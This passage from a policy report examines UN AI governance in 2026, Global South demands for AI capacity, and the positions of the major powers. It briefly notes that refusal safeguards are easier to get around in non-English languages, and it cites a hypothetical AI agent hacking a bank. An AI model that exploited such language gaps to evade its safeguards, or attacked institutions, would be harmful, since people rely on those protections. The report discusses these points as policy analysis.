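The three routes in the Scientific Panel's November 2026 brief (using existing AI, adapting it or building it) can be used to judge which of these kinds of help a country needs. According to Xinhua, the Panel's members advised governments to start from the problem they want to solve, then pick technology that suits their budget and national goals. *UN AI Panel Member* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that one member similarly advised African governments to identify their communities' problems before deciding what data and equipment to acquire.

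Using an existing system is the quickest option. A health ministry can subscribe to a chatbot within days, but it needs people who can tell whether the answers are safe, and the supplier can change the product or its price. Adapting an open-weight model takes more skill, but the Panel's members found that it can produce successful language models at modest cost, using rented computing time and local data. Building a new model gives a country the most control and costs the most, although a narrow model that recognises crop disease from photographs is far cheaper than a general one that competes with the leading companies' models.

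All three routes depend on local data. The Panel's members concluded that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any part of an AI system, but currently attract the least investment. A set of transcribed conversations in Wolof, a Senegalese language, can be used to test a commercial chatbot this year, adapt an open-weight model next year and test whatever replaces both, while chips lose much of their value over the same period. Data's reusability probably also explains the low investment, because whoever pays to collect it can't easily keep the benefits once others use it.

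According to the United Nations financing report of 2025, UK Biobank, a British collection of health data, has provided curated data sets to 30,000 researchers worldwide while maintaining strict privacy rules. The figure doesn't show how many of them worked in poorer countries or what they achieved. Rich institutions could gain the most from open data if they have more computing power and staff to use it.

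Adaptation also leaves a country partly dependent on others. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can build data centres through its own companies and still rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. Its AI capacity would grow, but its government would not gain much more control. This is a good reason to treat capacity and independence as separate goals. A clinic may reasonably accept a foreign model that works, but a government that runs its tax system on one has more to lose if the supplier withdraws.

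### Languages and local testing

According to Boechat, the language gaps that the Panel's members found are large in Africa, where models do much worse in many local languages than in English or French. Models learn mostly from text, and some languages have very little of it online. Much of the training that teaches models to refuse dangerous requests is also in English, which probably explains why the protections are easier to get around in some other languages.

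The Panel's members recommend testing models in local languages, including dialects, before putting them into public services. Native speakers write questions and agree on good answers, and evaluators then compare how well the model does in the local language and in English. UNIN notes that such tests let countries assess systems in their own languages and contexts. The tests cost little compared with training a model, and a government can reuse them whenever a supplier releases a new version. This makes them one of the more promising uses of a small grant, particularly for a country that will mostly use AI built elsewhere.

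Morocco is also trying to improve the tools. In September 2026, its digital ministry and Mistral AI, a French company, announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija, and transcribe speech in Arabic, French and English. Morocco also aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030. The value of both efforts will depend on results that the announcements can't yet show, such as how often the tools misunderstand Darija speakers and how many certified people find work that uses their training.

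### A clinic trial and an 87% success rate

The Panel's members wrote that AI applications for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. One of the better-documented cases comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI compared almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes for possible mistakes and others did not. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the assistant. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in whether patients said they felt better. OpenAI had an interest in a good result because it supplied the model.

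How Penda introduced the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Access alone did little to change how clinicians responded to its warnings. Early on, 35% to 40% of visits in the assisted group ended with a serious warning unresolved. The share fell to about 20% after Penda had colleagues coach each other and managers track how clinicians used the tool. This supports capacity-building over simply handing out products, although Penda still relied on an American company's model.

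The United Nations financing report describes a GIZ course in which officials study AI governance over five modules, using scenarios and case studies from particular countries. They learn to design regulatory sandboxes, tools for assessing the impact of algorithms, and guidelines for buying AI systems. Guterres wrote that over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", and that this showed that such help was effective. He gave no source, number of participants or list of countries.

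It isn't clear what the 87% measures. An individual official can't implement a national strategy, so the figure presumably counts graduates whose governments took some action, but "implemented" could mean anything from publishing a document to paying for a programme. Counting graduates instead of countries could also inflate the result. If 100 people from 15 countries took the course, and 87 of them came from five countries that later published strategies, the success rate would be 87% even though the other ten countries had published none.

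The claim also lacks a comparison group. Governments already writing a strategy are the most likely to send officials on a course about AI governance, so many of them would have finished their strategies without the training. The claim also fits poorly with other parts of the same report, in which Guterres noted that many countries with strategies had yet to produce clear plans for carrying them out. He also warned that funders lack a shared understanding of which measures close gaps in AI capacity.

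The 87% figure is weak evidence that the training caused anything, even if the officials who took it found it valuable. GIZ could make the figure far more useful by naming the countries, recording what each had in place before the course, and comparing them with similar countries that applied but did not get a place.

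## What do Global South governments want, and how do the major powers respond?

Governments in the Global South broadly agree that they want AI diplomacy to give them a part in making the rules, along with money, computing power, useful data and a free choice of suppliers. They agree less on whether national control is worth paying extra for, and on how far safety rules might hold them back. The United States rejects AI governance through the UN and promotes exports of American technology instead. China supports the UN's role and has also founded its own organisation in Shanghai. European governments back the UN's work but care more than the G77 about keeping its scientific work independent of governments.

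### A seat, money and a choice of suppliers

In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, according to the UN's record of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the bloc, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that in practice its members wanted a bigger part in nominating the Scientific Panel's experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Northern governments firmly opposed any such link.

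Both sides had reasonable concerns, since ministers are more likely to use findings that answer their own questions, but a government that can steer a panel can also keep it away from embarrassing subjects. The North largely got its way. Both sides agreed that large technology companies should not influence the Panel, although Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

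The South Centre told the Global Dialogue in July 2026 that governments need to back their AI commitments with financing and measurable progress. At the Paris summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, described access for all as part of AI governance and said the Global South was shortest of computing power, talent, data and finance. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy calls for investment in skills and computing, and for data sets that reflect African languages.

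Governments also ask for technology transfer, meaning the know-how and rights to make or modify a technology as well as the finished product. This is harder to grant than money because private companies own most of the technology developing countries want, and governments can rarely order them to share it. Danish, who works at the South Centre but gives personal views, makes the related complaint that large AI companies collect data in developing countries, process it abroad and keep most of the value. Danish wants the Scientific Panel to estimate how much value leaves these countries and how they could retain more of it.

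Leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, combined several of these demands in a statement on AI issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI and develop its own.

Small states have less bargaining power. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both and called the power to stop a system "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

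A company could decline to sell to a country of under 300,000 people on those terms, so Barbados would probably need to insist on them jointly with other countries. A kill switch would also not stop an attacker abroad who used a model that Barbados never bought. The demand for compensation covers that case better, though a small country might struggle to collect from a foreign company.

### Where Global South governments disagree

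National control often conflicts with cheap access. Renting a foreign company's model is far cheaper at first than running a national data centre. India's economy is large enough to subsidise chips for its own start-ups. A small island state could get far more for its money by sharing equipment with its neighbours, but it would have to accept that another government might host its data or decide who gets computing time first.

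Governments also differ over where to negotiate. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026. Others have joined smaller groups. El Salvador co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, less than two weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. A government that wants offers from both the United States and China has good reason to join groups led by each, as Kazakhstan did when it joined Pax Silica in June and signed up to China's new organisation in July.

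Safety is perhaps the most sensitive disagreement. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." If the few countries with leading developers decide how fast AI may advance, they could also restrict chip sales or the release of open-weight models, which would keep latecomers behind. A limit that applied only to the largest new models would do little direct harm to most developing countries, since hardly any of them train such models. It would harm them more if it also delayed cheaper models, which often draw on frontier advances.

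### The United States: adoption without global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council in September 2026 against a "drift toward global governance", an argument he has made for over a year. At the New Delhi summit in February, he said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that in September 2025 the American government argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should keep control of their own policies.

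There is a good practical case against binding global rules on AI. UN members took eleven months after adopting the Global Digital Compact to agree on the terms of a scientific panel with no regulatory power, and AI systems change a great deal in that time. A binding agreement among 193 states would take much longer, and its rules might be outdated before they took effect. Slow approval could also delay useful tools in clinics and schools that have few alternatives.

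American officials also have political reasons. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In that plan, the government objected to "burdensome regulations", to cultural agendas at odds with American values, and to the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence in international bodies. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts his position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

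The United States instead offers its technology. A presidential order of July 2025 promotes exports of American AI as a package, so that other countries adopt American standards along with the products. Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this approach. In June 2026 it grew to 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement favouring AI-led growth, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

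For a ministry that needs a working system soon, buying from leading companies may well be the quickest option, but it builds much less local capacity. The State Department's first funding offer under Pax Silica is for three agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each, to build a platform that tracks and speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. The platform could help trade but won't train many AI engineers.

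Access also depends on US government decisions. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings summarised said many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

The American position still allows agreements with individual countries. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington can accept such a deal without giving a UN body any authority.

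### China: the UN and a new organisation in Shanghai

China's Vice Foreign Minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council in September 2025 that countries urgently need a consensus on governing AI so that the technology serves everyone, according to his ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China, unlike the United States, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. Chinese diplomats have also urged the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

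The case for this approach is that every state has one vote in the General Assembly, while the smaller groups that write most AI rules exclude most of the world. A country without computing power or experts also gains little from a right to regulate. China has its own interests, since developing countries are a majority in the Assembly and a large market for Chinese technology, but the argument may still be sound.

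China then went further than the UN by signing an agreement with 28 other countries on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The 29 signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, so signatories would normally have to ratify it before it took effect.

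WAICO's stated aims are broad: to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions no budget, membership fees, voting rules or power to bind members. Those details would show whether a small member has real influence in an organisation that China hosts and may largely fund.

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders pledged to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, although creating a separate body looks inconsistent with supporting a central role for the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. He also said no handful of countries or companies could govern AI.

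Speakers at the Brookings discussion were less impressed with WAICO. They noted that it had few African members and no Western ones, and described it as mostly optics, without clear commitments. (Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which compete with Chinese suppliers.) Participants suggested that Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models than Chinese diplomats had through formal promises.

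Those models also raise the worry about dependence. Speakers at the same discussion said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford. China replies that, unlike an exclusive club, it helps partners build domestic capability and narrow the "intelligence gap".

How convincing this is depends on what a country adopts. If a university downloads a Chinese open-weight model, the developer can't switch it off, and local engineers can modify it. A ministry that rents a Chinese company's cloud service has no such protection, and it wouldn't with an American supplier either. The university would still depend on someone else for newer versions, and Tanner and colleagues report that Chinese companies have begun to stage their releases under commercial pressure. A country could reduce the risk by keeping copies of several models and testing whether its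 services still work when it swaps one for another.

### European governments

The European Union has binding AI rules at home and mostly wants the UN to supply trustworthy evidence. At the Global Dialogue, its representative said that governments need a baseline of credible science, produced independently, and cautioned them against a race to the bottom. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, so it works with the United States on supply chains while disagreeing with it about the UN.

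Several European governments want stronger controls too. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, reported in September that Germany, Canada and others had called for a global body without the United States. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed a call from Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models, which appears to be the same initiative. France has its own Paris Call for AI Security. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron said that countries should require agreement with its principles in return for access to their markets. This would work best for a large market like the EU, although small states could benefit if companies then applied the same standards everywhere.

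### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The General Assembly usually appoints experts without a vote. On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a vote on the 40 members of the Scientific Panel. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions.

The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions and a possible conflict of interest. The UN's record contains no explanation for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

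Many American allies broke with Washington and voted in favour, according to an Associated Press story in The Republic. But 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no recorded vote, and supporting the Panel required very little of governments. The result is good evidence that most of those voting wanted shared scientific assessments, but much weaker evidence of whether they would pay for AI capacity abroad.

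### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Some accounts say all 193 UN members took part, but that seems to be the number that could attend.

Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, since the whole General Assembly had already adopted resolutions on AI. He probably meant discussions outside the UN, where the Advisory Body had found 118 countries missing from seven major initiatives.

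The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries build capacity and don't just gain access.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern AI, so closing them needs sustained investment.
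- Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a useful place to bring them together.

The wording is close to what the G77 had asked for, but a co-chairs' summary is not binding, and these four points specify no amount of funding or deadline. The American speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked mainly about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The disagreement over the UN's authority therefore remained. The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more meeting, in May 2027, so developing countries will also have to work to keep the seat they have just gained.

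### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and organisers expected Chinese experts to attend. Guterres asked member states to begin work on a shared framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

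Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

The summit also issued a Call to Action for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to give every country basic access.

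A regional pool would suit the Caribbean well. One small country might leave an expensive cluster idle for much of the day, while ten countries could keep it busy and share its engineers. They would have to agree on who hosts it, who gets priority and which data may cross borders, and find somebody to pay for it. Neither Xinhua nor allAfrica mentions a contribution to such a pool.

### Does capacity compete with safety?

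Before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African technology site, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking very probably comes from the UN's own analysis, "Insights from Written Submissions", which is listed on the Dialogue's website.

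The ranking is weaker evidence of a conflict than it seems. Respondents to the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own response, could choose up to four themes for urgent action and weren't asked to put them in order, so "first" presumably means the theme chosen by the most respondents in a group. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. The question was also about active engagement by the respondent's own organisation, so a safety research group that chose safety may only have been describing its work.

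At Bridgetown, Mottley argued that the two goals depend on each other. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit, she said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Gill supported this with World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. There are more than three times as many high-income countries, but they still have over twenty times as many teams per country.

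In practice, testing AI models and adapting them require many of the same resources. The staff and data that a ministry needs to test a health chatbot in a Caribbean creole would also help it adapt a model. But countries don't need to repeat every test. Checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise, and a small state would do better to rely on a trusted institute abroad. Testing at home also can't protect a country from a model run elsewhere. According to Xinhua, Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

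AI safety and wider access to AI compete when money is short or when rules slow deployment. A grant spent on a testing team can't also pay for tools that advise farmers. Guterres said at Bridgetown that AI models cannot evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety. If governments applied the same principle to deployment, the countries with the fewest testers would get useful tools last. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that its spread in the Global South needed to speed up. Microsoft would profit from faster adoption, but clinics with too few doctors might also reasonably want it.

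Matching the checks to the danger is one way to limit the conflict. A translation tool for tourists would need much less testing than a system that decides who receives welfare payments. Regional GPU pools could also help if their members reserved some computing time for testing from the start.
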